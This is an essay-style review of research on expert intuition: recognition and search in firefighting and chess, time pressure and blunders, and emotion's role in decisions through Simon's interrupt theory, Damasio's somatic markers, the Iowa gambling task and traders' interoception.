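None of these studies assessed whether the decisions were good. The fireground researchers left that question out deliberately, although they did come across errors of judgment. Butler, Bowers and colleagues (2021), however, had a standard to compare decisions with in *Decision Making Within and Outside Standard Operating Procedures*. They put 43 UK incident commanders, with an average of nearly 23 years' service, through two simulations. One was a contained fire in a high-rise flat, for which the standard procedure was adequate. In the other, children had fallen into a remote sinkhole, and the rules allowed commanders to depart from procedure to save life. Only five commanders departed from procedure in the sinkhole rescue alone, while 18 did so in the flat fire alone, five in both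 and 15 in neither.

The researchers had predicted that commanders would stick to procedure at the sinkhole, because people under stress tend to follow rules. Stress does not explain why so many departed from procedure at the flat fire, typically by sending in one crew without the required second crew to protect them. Perhaps the fire looked so familiar that they felt safe without the second crew. Either way, long experience did not lead most of them to improvise where the guidance allowed it and follow procedure where it did not. However, the commanders were judged on compliance with guidance, and one who broke the rules at the flat fire might still have put it out.

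### Cues that experts cannot at first name

If experts recognise situations by cues, it should be possible to identify those cues even when the experts cannot list them. The best-known attempt concerns nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit. Klein recounts it in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), written with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist famous for his work on errors in intuitive judgment. The nurses could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, but they could not at first say how. Two researchers, Crandall and Getchell-Reiter, then questioned them in detail about specific incidents.

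In the interviews, the nurses described a range of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so the nurses could hardly have learned them from general medical knowledge. Researchers confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and turned them into a training programme.

This is better evidence for the model than another count of decisions made without comparing options, because it identifies what the experts were responding to. However, we can't judge the nurses' accuracy from it without also knowing how often they suspected an infection in a healthy infant. Interviews about memorable cases are likely to miss most of these false alarms.

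Choosing which experts to study raises a similar problem. According to Kahneman and Klein, researchers who study experts at work most often identify them by their colleagues' judgment. Kahneman and Klein accept this method where colleagues agree and their agreement reflects real successes, such as fires that spread less under one captain than under another. This is reasonable, but it is hard to check how far a reputation rests on results. The fireground study selected people by rank and experience rather than by systematic peer ratings, and some departments chose which officers the researchers could interview.

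Radiology allows a cleaner test, because later examination shows which patients had cancer. Karla Evans and colleagues showed radiologists mammograms for half a second each and asked how likely the patient was to have cancer. Their answers were better than chance, even when the image showed only the opposite breast, which had no visible tumour. Half a second is too short to search an image part by part, so the radiologists must have picked up something from its overall appearance. But doctors need more accuracy than that to make a diagnosis. The task also tested only recognition, since the radiologists did not have to choose a treatment or imagine how it would go.

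### Whether the first option is a good one

The model depends on experts' first ideas being good. Otherwise, commanders would have to reject one option after another and would lose the time they saved by not comparing options. *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess* (Klein, Wolf and colleagues, 1995) tested this by asking players to think aloud, and found that the first move a player considered was usually much better than a random legal move. This rules out the idea that people generate options blindly and rely entirely on evaluation to find the good ones. The result is still modest, because even a weak player ignores most legal moves.

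A stricter test compares people's first ideas with their later ones. Johnson and Raab (2003), in *Take The First*, showed handball players videos of attacks and paused each one at a moment of decision. The players named the first action that came to mind, then any others they could think of, and finally the one they judged best. They chose their first idea about 60% of the time. Raab and Johnson (2007), in *Expertise-Based Differences in Search and Option-Generation Strategies*, extended this work in a two-year study that also tracked players' eye movements. They too found that the first option was often better than later ones.

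Other handball research is less clear. *When to blink and when to think* studied 54 players and found that those who preferred to decide intuitively chose faster and better than those who preferred to deliberate. But the experts were also more intuitive, so skill may explain part of the difference. Hinz (2023) found no difference in decision time between elite and amateur players in one test, and in another the elite players took longer.

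Chess is useful for studying these choices because grandmasters and computer programs can rate every move. *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (Medvegy, Raab and colleagues, 2022) tested 34 players, from club players to grandmasters. The players came up with about three moves per position and often chose the first. On average, the first move was better than the second, and the second better than the third.

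The most recent test had a weaker result. In *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent* (2026), Raab, Klenk and colleagues gave the same four positions to 92 players, most of them weaker than the strongest players in the earlier study. The players had 15 seconds to choose a move, 45 seconds to add others, and four minutes to calculate and make a final choice. They kept their first move in only 37% of cases. Their first moves had slightly higher ratings than their later ones, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

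Raab and colleagues conclude that taking the first option becomes reliable only at higher levels of skill. They had predicted in advance that weaker players would gain less from it. They had also predicted that stronger players would think of fewer moves, but in the two tactical positions higher-rated players thought of more, on every rating scale the researchers used (correlations of 0.25 to 0.46). The researchers say that quick choices were no worse than considered ones, but the average expert rating was 2.3 for moves made under time pressure and 2.9 for moves made with more time, where the best move scored 5. The study used only four positions, some of which had several good moves, so these results are not decisive, but they suggest that a player below master level who has a few minutes to spare should use them.

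These experiments matter all the more because the model can describe almost any decision after the fact. A commander who acts at once fits the first variant, one who puzzles over the situation fits the second, and one who goes through several actions fits the third. If commanders compare options, one can say that they lacked the relevant experience, as at the pumping station. Even the captain who had no idea what was happening under his feet counts as a case of recognition, because he noticed that the fire did not match his expectations. The fireground researchers also tried to separate recognition from following a rule of the form "if x, do y", but found the boundary too blurred.

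The recognition account predicts that experts in familiar situations will rarely compare options, and that their first ideas will generally be better than their later ones. To test either claim, researchers have to decide beforehand who counts as an expert and which situations are familiar. The chess studies come closest to this because players have ratings. The fireground interviews do not meet this requirement, because the main evidence that a situation was familiar was that the officer treated it as familiar.

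### Why one acceptable option can be enough

Klein and colleagues connected their model to Simon's idea of satisficing. The lieutenant at the overpass judged each option in turn and stopped at the first one he thought would work, rather than looking for the best. A house seller who accepts the first offer above a set price chooses in a similar way. However, the seller cannot control the order in which buyers appear, while a commander's memory supplies the options, starting with the most typical.

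Klein and colleagues thought Simon's 1955 paper had not explained how people can expect to find a satisfactory option without going through all the possibilities. Recognition fills this gap because experience brings promising options to mind first, which makes satisficing much faster. If each option that comes to a commander's mind has a four in five chance of being workable, the commander will examine an average of 1.25 options (1 divided by 0.8) to find one that works. If the chance were one in six, the average would be six.

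Taking options one at a time also means that the commander nearly always has something to act on. In elimination by aspects, a procedure described by the psychologist Amos Tversky, one discards the options that fail on the most important feature, then those that fail on the next, and so on until only one is left. If the roof starts to give way halfway through, a commander using this procedure would still be choosing among several options. The last option left may also fail on a feature that nobody has checked.

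A closer match is to take one option at a time and check it against a minimum standard for each feature, as someone might do with job offers. But the commanders imagined the action and looked for trouble instead of going down a list of standards. This can reveal a problem that nobody would have put on a list, such as the strain of a harness on the back of a woman lying face down. It can also miss an obvious problem, as with the ladder belt, which the commanders might have caught with a checklist that included "does it fit?"

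Klein later extended the argument in "The Fiction of Optimization", a chapter in a book on bounded rationality edited by Gerd Gigerenzer and Reinhard Selten. He argued that the conditions for finding an optimal choice hardly ever hold outside the laboratory. Goals would have to be precise, values and circumstances would have to be stable, and someone would have to work out the options and their consequences in detail. At the overpass, nobody had quantified how much risk to the crew was acceptable for a given gain in the woman's safety, and the situation changed when she began to slip. The lieutenant's list of options was also incomplete, so even if he had carefully scored every device he thought of, he would still have chosen one that didn't work.

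This is a strong argument against telling commanders to optimise, but a weaker one against judging their decisions afterwards by the best available choice. In chess, a computer program can usually find a move that is the best or very close to it, and researchers use such programs to judge human intuition. Even at the overpass, the lieutenant could later see that the rope would have been better than the belt, without knowing the best possible rescue.

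Comparing options may still be useful, and a person can compare two without claiming that either is the best there is. Klein and colleagues thought it would be useless to require such comparisons under time pressure, and the earlier research they cite supports them on that point. In two studies, people who had learned analytic methods of choice made better decisions when they had enough time, but showed no sign of benefiting when time was short. The case against comparing options is therefore strong for a lieutenant with less than a minute to decide, but much weaker for a commander who can safely wait.

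## How much experts recognise and how much they calculate

Thinking longer helps a fire commander who can safely wait only if it adds something to what recognition has already supplied. Psychologists have long debated how much it adds in chess, where they can measure skill, vary the time allowed and check every move. Both sides accept that masters recognise patterns and also search, working through possible moves and replies. They disagree about what makes a master better than a club player. De Groot, and later Chase and Simon, attributed the difference mainly to recognition, while Holding attributed it to search, general knowledge and the ability to evaluate positions.

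Cutting chess players' thinking time should help to show how much they rely on recognition, which takes a second or so, and how much on search, which takes much longer. Gobet puts the speed of human search at perhaps ten positions a minute. At that rate, a player can examine 30 positions in the three minutes that a tournament move takes on average, but only five in half a minute and less than one in five seconds. Masters in a hurry should play nearly as well as usual and keep most of their lead over weaker players if skill lies mainly in recognition, but play much worse and lose some of that lead if it depends heavily on search.

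### What players lose when they have less time

The world champion Garry Kasparov sometimes played a whole national team at once, facing between four and eight opponents. In *The Roles of recognition processes and look-ahead search*, Gobet and Simon (1996) used the results to estimate how strongly he played with far less time per move than in a tournament. Chess strength is measured on the Elo scale, where a player rated 200 points above the opponent has about a 76% chance of winning (Chassy and Gobet, 2011, *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*). After Gobet and Simon added four more matches, Kasparov's median performance was 2,682, about 70 points below his usual tournament strength in those years if we take that to be 2,750. A player with a 70-point advantage would be expected to score about 60%. Gobet and Simon concluded that recognition plays a much larger part than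 looking ahead in chess at this level.

The matches are useful evidence because only Kasparov was short of time, so his opponents could punish any decline in his play. But his results varied widely. The middle half covered a range of about 200 rating points, and in a match over six boards, losing one game instead of winning it lowers the estimated rating by more than 100. Kasparov also still had time to search. A player who divides three minutes among six boards has half a minute for each, which is enough to check a few lines.

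Blitz chess leaves less time for search, because each player has only about five minutes for the whole game. In *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, Burns (2004) reasoned that if fast processes such as recognition explain much of the difference between players, blitz results should correspond closely to ordinary ratings, and in tournament records they did. According to Gobet and Chassy, performance at about five seconds a move shared 81% of its variance with ratings from games at about 180 seconds a move.

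This does not mean that recognition accounts for 81% of a player's skill. Shared variance is the square of a correlation, here 0.9, and a correlation measures how closely two sets of scores line up, regardless of how high they are. Suppose three players lose an average of 20, 40 and 60 hundredths of a pawn per move in slow games, and 70, 90 and 110 in blitz. The correlation is 1, although all three play far worse in blitz. Blitz results would not show the decline either, because both players in a game are short of time and their mistakes partly cancel out. Even with a correlation of 0.9, blitz results predict a player's rating imprecisely. If ratings have a standard deviation of 200 points, the prediction will typically be wrong by almost 90.

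Burns also expected that restricting search would narrow the differences between players, though less so at higher skill, and the tournament records supported this. But van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, doubted that strong players depend especially on fast processes. They found that differences in skill predicted results less well as time limits got tighter, both on an internet chess server and in world championship matches. This suggests that the best players lose something important when they cannot search. It could also mean that fast games contain more accidents, which would make any result harder to predict.

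In 1988, Calderwood, Klein and Crandall had two grandmasters grade the moves from normal and speed chess games, and the loss of quality in speed chess seemed small. However, the grandmasters' grades did not distinguish masters from average players even in normal games, so they could easily have missed a larger loss.

Chabris and Hearst (2003) used a chess program to count top grandmasters' blunders in rapid and slow games. The rapid games came from six editions of a tournament in Monaco, where players had less than 30 seconds a move on average. The slow games were between the same players, at about three minutes a move. Chabris and Hearst generally counted a move as a blunder if it was at least 1.5 pawns worse than the program's choice. The grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in the slow games and 6.85 in the rapid ones. Chabris and Hearst called the difference "definite and substantial"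 and took it as evidence against the view that recognition matters more than search.

In *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, Gobet replied that the same numbers support recognition. Players had less than a sixth of the time and made only 36.5% more blunders. He argued that blunders should have risen more if search were the key to skill. But this depends on how quickly further search stops helping. If the first few positions a player examines reveal most blunders, a player could lose five-sixths of the search and still avoid most of them, even if search was essential. Gobet accepted that, without a numerical prediction or figures for weaker players, nobody could say whether the increase was large.

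The difference was large enough to matter for the grandmasters. The rapid games lasted about 49 moves a side, so it comes to one extra blunder every five or six games. Between equal opponents, a blunder of 1.5 pawns usually loses the game. A count of blunders also leaves out small inaccuracies, and Gobet thinks top players lose more games through these than through gross mistakes.

The measured blunder rate also depends on the program used to check the games. Jeremic, Vukmirovic and Radojicic (2010), in *Does Playing Blindfold Chess Reduce the Quality of Game*, checked the same rapid games with a stronger program and found 7.21 blunders per 1,000 moves. They did not recheck the slow games, so this figure cannot be compared with the old 5.02. In rapid games from 2002 to 2007, the rate had fallen to 5.84. The players had higher ratings by then, but Jeremic and colleagues give more weight to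 players having adapted to the shorter time limits that tournaments used from 2000 onwards. If they are right, how much a time limit harms play depends partly on how much practice players have had with it.

Online chess now provides far more games, with a record of each player's clock. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, studied games from the website Lichess. Players lost the equivalent of 0.60 pawns per move on average while they had more than half their time left, and 1.36 pawns when they had less than 5% left. Part of this increase may arise because players tend to run short of time in games that are already difficult.

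Dziwniel and Lu trained a neural network to predict human moves from the board, the players' ratings and their use of time, so that they could separate the effect of the clock from that of the position. When people had less than 5% of their time left, they blundered on 11.6% of moves, and the network predicted 11.4%. When the researchers gave the network the same positions with plenty of time on the clock, its predicted blunder rate fell to 9.0%. By this estimate, the clock accounts for about a fifth of the blunders people make in severe time trouble, and the rest would have happened anyway. This fits an earlier analysis of chess errors by Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, which Collins describes in *Why Do People Make Mistakes in Chess (or Medicine or Driving)?* They found that the difficulty of a position can predict errors better than the player's skill or the time available.

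The network's estimate comes from patterns in past games, though, and nobody tested it by giving real players the same positions with more time. It also reveals little about slow thinking, because players in these games took an average of 4.5 seconds a move even with plenty of time left, and 1.2 seconds when they had almost none. The comparison is therefore mostly between fast play and even faster play, and at the faster pace people may not have time to take in the board properly, let alone calculate. Time pressure seems to affect players at every level. *Otter* (2026), which presents another model of human play, reports that information about the time limit and the clock improved the model's predictions in all 11 rating brackets.

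### Whether better players look further ahead

De Groot had players think aloud and found little difference in how much stronger and weaker players searched. He thought that the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes. But according to Chassy and Gobet, most of de Groot's analyses compared grandmasters with candidate masters, who are themselves rated about 600 points above the average player, and this could have hidden a difference that exists over the whole range of skill. Later studies that included weaker players consistently found that stronger players search more, although in some, grandmasters searched much less than masters.

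Chassy and Gobet suspect that this inconsistency comes from the positions used in the studies, since a grandmaster has no reason to search deeply when the answer is obvious. Campitelli and Gobet (2004) therefore gave players very complex positions and found that stronger players looked further ahead, searched faster and examined more positions. Strong masters' figures on these measures were sometimes ten times as high as in earlier studies, evidently because the earlier positions had given them too little reason to calculate.

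The same study also supports the view that experts rely on recognition. When players had at most ten seconds for each problem, a grandmaster solved nearly half of them and a weak club player less than 5%. A gap this large in so little time is hard to explain by patient calculation. However, the comparison involves only one player at each level, so it is mainly illustrative, and even the grandmaster failed to solve about half the problems in that time.

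Connors, Burns and Campitelli (2011), in *Expertise in complex decision making*, repeated de Groot's study with 22 players, half of them grandmasters or international masters. Their results supported his overall conclusions, but the stronger group searched faster than the weaker one. If masters also calculate faster, they can fit more search into the few seconds blitz chess allows, and some of the correlation between blitz results and ratings may come from quick calculation. Gobet's figure of ten positions a minute would then be too low for masters.

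Moxley and colleagues (2012) used a chess program to compare the move that players preferred when they started thinking about a tactical problem with their final choice. Experts and less skilled players both ended up with better moves, on easy and difficult problems alike. This is compatible with the studies of first options, which found that a good move often came to mind first, since a good first move can still be worse than the final one. But calculation helps more in tactical problems with a clear best move than in most positions. Medvegy and colleagues found that players at lower skill levels were more vulnerable in tactical positions than in strategic ones, especially under time pressure.

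All these studies compare people who differ in many ways, or the start and end of a single decision. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) followed the same people as they improved at a simpler game. Players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The researchers fitted a computer model to each person's moves. The model scores a position by counting certain patterns of pieces, randomly omitting some, and searches ahead along the sequences of moves it rates most promising. Its planning depth is the length of the sequence it rates best. The model also predicted response times and eye movements to some extent, which makes it more credible that people were doing something similar.

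Thirty people played against computer opponents over five sessions and gained about 90 Elo points. The researchers attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. The players did not get better at judging how much each pattern was worth. They moved faster in the later sessions, so longer thinking does not explain the gain. Among 1,000 users of a phone app with at least 100 games each, planning depth also increased with experience, but these players did get better at judging the patterns.

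This is good evidence that people search more deeply as they learn a game. It is weaker evidence about experts, because a hundred games is far less practice than a chess master's thousands of hours, and *Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) describes the game as relatively simple. Van Opheusden and colleagues expect knowledge of less obvious patterns to matter more in chess. Deeper search also did not guarantee better play. When the researchers limited another 30 people to 5, 10 or 20 seconds a move, those with more time planned further ahead but played no better. The model suggests that these players also overlooked more of what was on the board.

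Recognition may have produced some of the deeper planning. Better players were more accurate at rebuilding from memory the patterns used in the model. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that players who perceive these patterns more clearly can evaluate more positions in the same time and so look further ahead.

### Playing chess while adding numbers

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who held that experts normally act without deliberating, tried another way to stop a player from calculating. They had an international master add up dictated numbers while playing against a slightly weaker master. The international master "more than held his own", and the brothers concluded that an expert can play fluently without time to identify problems and make plans.

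Gobet and Chassy point out that the brothers do not give the difference in skill between the players, compare the master's play with and without the numbers, or consider how the arrangement affected the opponent. The difference in skill matters a great deal because the master should normally score about 64% against someone 100 rating points weaker. A score of 50% against that opponent would mean a loss of 100 points in playing strength, and even a master who won narrowly could have played worse than usual.

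Robbins and colleagues (1995) ran controlled experiments on the same question. Players chose substantially worse moves in tactical positions when a second task occupied their "central executive", the psychologist Alan Baddeley's term for the part of working memory that directs attention. Gobet and Chassy treat this as evidence that the Dreyfuses underestimated conscious calculation.

Tactical positions may be the wrong test if the Dreyfuses' master won by an intuitive feel for long-term strategy, but Gobet and Chassy find this unlikely because nearly every game between masters reaches a point where exact calculation decides it. A better defence of the Dreyfuses is that a demanding second task may disturb recognition as well as search. Players have to direct their attention around the board to find patterns, so worse moves do not prove that only calculation suffered. Still, the controlled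 result is much stronger evidence than a single informal contest, and it makes it hard to believe that masters can play at full strength while another task occupies their attention.

### How recognition and search work together

Recognition and search are hard to weigh against each other because chess players rely on recognition to search. They can search only by ignoring nearly all the possible moves. A typical middle-game position has about 35 legal moves, so looking at every possibility four moves ahead (two by each side) would mean examining about 1.5 million positions. At ten positions a minute, that would take more than three months. Considering only two moves at each step leaves 30 positions, which take three minutes. The player has to pick the right two, and does so largely by recognition. Gobet and Simon made this point against Holding in the title of their 1998 reply, *Pattern recognition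 makes search possible*.

Suppose a player sees a familiar formation of pawns around the enemy king and thinks of sacrificing a bishop. The player imagines the king capturing it and sees another familiar pattern, which suggests a knight check. The position after the king's reply suggests bringing in the queen. Eventually the player recognises a position as winning and stops, or recognises that the king has escaped and goes back to try something else. The player is searching throughout, but uses recognition to come up with moves, choose which replies to examine and judge the final position.

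Gobet's computer program SEARCH simulates how chess players combine recognition and calculation. In a version with 150,000 chunks, meant to approximate a grandmaster, templates generate 62% of the moves the program considers, smaller chunks 23% and general rules of thumb 15%. These percentages describe the program, and nobody has measured them in a grandmaster. Stored patterns help the program look further ahead by suggesting the next move and helping it keep track of the imagined position, but they also let it stop early when it can judge a familiar position without more analysis. On balance, average search depth rises with skill. A finding that experts search more deeply is therefore not evidence against recognition, since a theory based on recognition predicts it.

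A study by Bilalić and colleagues, which Chassy and Gobet summarise, gives more direct evidence that good search needs stored patterns. The researchers tested players on positions from openings they specialised in and from openings they did not play. Players solved problems from their own openings about one standard deviation better, roughly the difference between a grandmaster and a master. Their general ability to calculate was the same in both cases, so most of the difference presumably came from what they knew.

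Even the best chess players do badly where they lack knowledge. Peter Jansen compared grandmasters' play with perfect play in endings with a king and queen against a king and rook. Textbooks treat this ending as elementary and give it only a few pages. On average, world-class grandmasters took four times as long to win as necessary, and in many cases they would only have drawn. They had only four pieces to keep track of, but calculation did not make up for the lack of reliable patterns.

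Players also use search to correct recognition, by looking ahead to check whether some detail of the position spoils the usual move. The fire lieutenant in the previous section did the same when he imagined using the harness and rejected it. Having less time for this check is probably why time pressure does so much damage in tactical positions, where one misplaced piece can turn a standard sacrifice into a blunder.

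Chabris and Hearst thought it was "perhaps fruitless" to argue over whether recognition or calculation dominates, while Gobet thought that experiments could still settle it. Experiments can measure how much worse a player does with less time or in unfamiliar positions, but the answer will vary with the task. Strong players rely mostly on recognition in simple positions or under time pressure, and they search extensively in complex positions when they have enough time, as Campitelli and Gobet concluded.

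Players adjust the balance between recognition and calculation from one move to the next. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) examined 1,000 blitz games by players rated 2,000 or higher. The players moved quickly when one move was clearly best. They took longest when a computer rated the best move only about a tenth of a pawn better than the alternatives, so a wrong choice would have done them little harm. But a player who cannot tell which of two moves is better has to calculate to find out whether they are equally good or one of them loses.

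## What emotion does in expert choice

A chess player who relies on recognition needs some way of noticing when a routine-looking position calls for calculation. A vague sense of danger might do this, and Gobet and Chassy observe that researchers since de Groot have often given emotion a part in intuition. But emotion could affect a choice in several ways. Alarm can make a nurse turn from one infant to another, dread can turn her against one treatment in favor of another, and unease can alert her that a case is less ordinary than it seems. Under severe stress, she may overlook a sign she would normally catch. Each of these effects needs its own evidence, since a pounding heart may draw her attention to an infant without helping her choose a treatment.

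### Emotion as an interruption

In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, Simon (1967) responded to the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had pointed out that human thinking begins in emotion and serves many motives at once, unlike the computer programs of the time. Simon assumed that people can attend to very little at any moment. They can still serve several needs by working on one goal until they reach it, get a good enough result, or run out of time or ideas, and then moving on to the next.

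Finishing one task before starting another fails when a need cannot wait. Someone who smells smoke while doing their accounts should not finish the accounts first. Simon concluded that people need an interrupt mechanism that monitors for urgent conditions while they are busy and can set the current task aside. He identified its operation with much of what we call emotional behaviour. Loud noises, hunger and anxious memories can trigger it. The interruption often arouses the body, and Simon assumed that people feel this arousal as emotion. He largely ignored the arousal and the feelings, so his theory is about how emotion affects attention.

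In this theory, interruptions usually help. A trained soldier who hears an approaching aircraft stops what they are doing and begins a long, practised sequence of actions. But interruptions do harm when the stimulus is both intense and persistent, because they keep breaking off the response to it, leaving the person panicked, without enough time to act.

Practice changes what interrupts people. A beginning cyclist keeps breaking off a conversation to watch the road, while a skilled one can ride and talk with few interruptions. Simon inferred that emotion should be strongest in unexpected and unfamiliar situations. But people also learn new cues that call for interruption, such as a change in a customer's expression. Simon thought these two kinds of learning have opposite effects on emotion in dealings with other people, and he did not predict which effect would be larger. Applied to experts,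 his theory suggests that they should feel alarm less often than novices, but sometimes at signs a novice would miss.

In *Reason in Human Affairs*, Simon connected emotion to bounded rationality. People can handle only a few problems at a time, and emotion helps them select those problems and stay focused on them. Simon thought people think harder and longer about information that comes with emotion, "a sort of hot dressing" in the words Smus quotes. He suggested that a reader may learn more about Stalin's purges from the novel *Darkness at Noon* than from a history book. But the added attention doesn't necessarily make people's conclusions more accurate. A reader may be just as absorbed by a novel that gets its social science wrong, so Simon added that novelists have to get it right.

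In a 1987 article on management, Simon distinguished more sharply between expert intuition and reactions to stress. Expert managers' intuition comes from learning and experience, and *Intuition in Organizations* (Hodgkinson, Sadler-Smith and colleagues, 2009) quotes his description of it as "analyses frozen into habit". A manager under stress may act just as quickly and be just as unable to explain why, but Simon thought that this reaction comes from more primitive urges and is usually inappropriate. For example, one manager might cancel a project because its early figures resemble those of past failures, and another might cancel it to escape an unpleasant meeting, but both might say that the project felt wrong.

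The distinction is useful, but reactions learned from experience are not always good guides. Simon himself noted in 1967 that the pain of failing to meet an urgent need can make people react more hastily and less sensibly the next time. A manager who once lost a fortune on a foreign venture may have learned to reject all foreign ventures, even good ones.

### Unease when something does not fit

The fire captain who ordered his crew out of a strangely hot and quiet house did not know what was wrong. According to Hodgkinson and colleagues, in several of Klein's cases a combination of cues did not "feel" right, and the person acted decisively on little more than unease or alarm. In the recognition-primed decision model, this feeling arises when events violate the expert's expectations.

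Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) developed Simon's idea by treating emotions as disturbances that accompany interruptions and conflicts among a person's goals and representations. A person who feels this kind of unease can tell that something is wrong but not what to do about it, so the feeling is most useful when there is a safe response that takes little time or money, such as ordering another blood test or pulling a crew back for a minute.

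Most of the evidence is stories told afterwards, which tend to leave out false alarms. The stories also cannot show whether the feeling influenced the decision. The captain may have become uneasy and so looked for a way out, or he may have noticed the mismatch, decided to leave and felt afraid as a result.

### How a bodily feeling could mark an option

The neurologist Antonio Damasio gave emotion a larger role. He and his colleagues studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area on the underside of the frontal lobes, behind the eyebrows. These patients scored normally on tests of memory and intelligence but made poor decisions in their own lives. Their families described them as emotionally flat and unable to learn from mistakes.

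Lakomski's *Cognition versus Emotion?* sets out Damasio's explanation for this, the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means bodily). When a choice leads to a bad outcome and a painful bodily state, the brain stores the connection. If the person later considers the same option or thinks of the outcome, the brain partly recreates that state, which works as an alarm. A good outcome leaves a marker that works as an incentive. Markers can shorten the list of options because the person may reject a negatively marked one at once, before deliberately comparing the rest.

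The signal can take two routes. In the "body loop", the body changes, for example by sweating, and the brain registers the change. In the "as-if loop", the brain produces the pattern of activity that the bodily change would have caused. Damasio thought a marker could influence people even when they do not consciously feel it, and he suggested that this might be a source of intuition.

Markers would steer a person towards or away from a particular answer to a problem, whereas Simon's interrupt mechanism only turns their attention to the problem.

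### The Iowa gambling task

Damasio's colleague Antoine Bechara and others tested the hypothesis with a card game. Players receive a loan of $2,000 in play money and choose one card at a time from four decks. They do not know that the game will end after 100 cards. Every card wins money, but some also carry a loss. The payoffs below come from the card-by-card list in Chiu and Lin (2007), *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*

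| Deck | Win on every card | Losses in ten cards | Net result of ten cards | Average per card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 | −$25 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 | −$25 |
| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | +$250 | +$25 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 | +$25 |

For deck B, the average is 100 − 0.1 × 1,250 = −25. The two decks that pay more on each card therefore lose money in the long run. This is hard to see at first, because deck B's first loss comes on the ninth card. Someone who draws only from deck B is $800 ahead after eight cards and $50 ahead after thirteen. The fourteenth card brings another $1,250 loss.

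In the Iowa studies, healthy players gradually moved to decks C and D, while patients with the brain damage kept preferring A and B. The researchers also measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat. Healthy players began to sweat slightly before choosing a card, especially from a risky deck. *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* reports that the patients reacted to wins and losses but did not develop this reaction before choosing.

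In 1997, Bechara and colleagues tested whether the bodily reaction came before conscious knowledge. They stopped ten healthy players and six patients at intervals to ask what they thought was going on. The healthy players began to choose well and to sweat ahead of risky choices before they could explain which decks were better. Some of the patients eventually worked out which decks were bad but still chose from them. If these findings are right, the body can steer people towards good choices before they know why, which is close to what experts report about their own intuition.

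### What the players knew

Tiago Maia and James McClelland repeated the experiment in 2004 with much more detailed questions, asking players to rate each deck and estimate what it paid. Players who chose well nearly always knew enough about the decks to explain their choices. The broad questions asked in 1997 had apparently missed much of what players knew.

The neonatal nurses could likewise name their cues under detailed questioning, so how intuitive a judgment appears can depend on how carefully someone asks about it.

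Maia and McClelland's result removes the main reason for thinking that players needed the marker. Bodily signals may still have influenced them, because a player could have both a marker and a conscious opinion. Lakomski reports that Sanfey and Cohen replied that the dispute is over what should count as evidence of an unconscious influence. That is a fair description, but Bechara and colleagues claimed that the influence came before knowledge, so they needed a test that could detect the knowledge.

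It is also doubtful whether healthy players usually learn which decks pay in the long run. One of Maia and McClelland's players still thought after 40 cards that deck B was good "because the winnings are still pretty high", then went back to it and lost another $1,250. Chiu and Lin suspected that people respond mainly to how often a deck loses. In the original game, deck C hardly ever produces a net loss, because its losses often just cancel the $50 win. Players may prefer it to deck A for that reason and not because it is profitable.

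To test this, they changed the amounts so that C lost as often as A, but kept each deck's net result over ten cards the same. The 48 students then chose C about as often as A, and preferred B and D, which rarely lost. Whether a deck made or lost money overall had no reliable effect on their choices, even when they played a second game of 100 cards. One modified game cannot explain every result from the original, but it suggests that people guided by feelings learned from outcomes may sense the risk of frequent small losses and miss the risk of a rare disaster, which is the kind of event a fire commander most needs to foresee.

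### What the skin measurements add up to

Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019), in *Sweating the small stuff*, gathered 20 studies that took bodily measurements from a total of 1,364 healthy people during the Iowa task. Across 15 of them, sweating before a choice had a correlation of 0.22 with success in the game, which corresponds to about 5% of the differences between players. Across eight studies, the difference in sweating between good and bad decks was smaller, equivalent to a correlation of 0.10, or 1% of the variation in sweating. Both results were statistically significant, but journals had probably published positive findings more readily than negative ones, so the true effects may be smaller.

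The individual studies also disagree. One found that better performance went with sweating after the outcome but not before the choice, while another found the reverse. A third found stronger reactions before choices from good decks, which is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis but makes sense if people sweat when a lot of money is at stake. In the original game, the bad decks also have the larger wins and losses, so people could sweat more before choosing from them because the stakes are larger, not because they judge the decks to be bad.

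In an earlier review, Barnaby Dunn and two colleagues had called the hypothesis elegant but short of supporting evidence, and the later figures give little reason to change that verdict for healthy people. The evidence from patients is still stronger. Their damage clearly affected their choices, but perhaps in some other way, such as by making it harder to abandon a deck that had paid well at the start.

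### Heartbeats on a London trading floor

Card games with students provide little evidence about experts. Kandasamy, Garfinkel and colleagues (2016), in *Interoceptive Ability Predicts Survival on a London Trading Floor*, studied 18 men at a hedge fund who traded futures, holding them for anything from seconds to a few hours. Traders often talk about gut feelings, and the researchers reasoned that people with better interoception, the ability to sense the body from within, should make better use of those feelings.

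Each trader sat at rest and silently counted his heartbeats, without feeling his pulse, over six periods of 25 to 50 seconds. His score was 100% minus his error as a percentage of the average of the true count and his own. Counting 30 beats when there were 40, for example, is an error of 10 out of 35 and scores 71%. The traders averaged 78.2%, and a comparison group of 48 other men, mostly students, averaged 66.9%. Over 40 beats, that is roughly the difference between counting 32 and 29.

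Traders with higher scores had made more money over the previous year. The scores accounted for 27% of the differences in profit among 16 traders, excluding a manager and one man whose profits were far above everyone else's. They also accounted for 34% of the differences in years of experience among all 18. Beginners averaged 68.7%, much like the comparison group, while traders with more than eight years' experience averaged 85.3%. Kandasamy and colleagues suggested that the market drives out traders who are poor at sensing their bodies.

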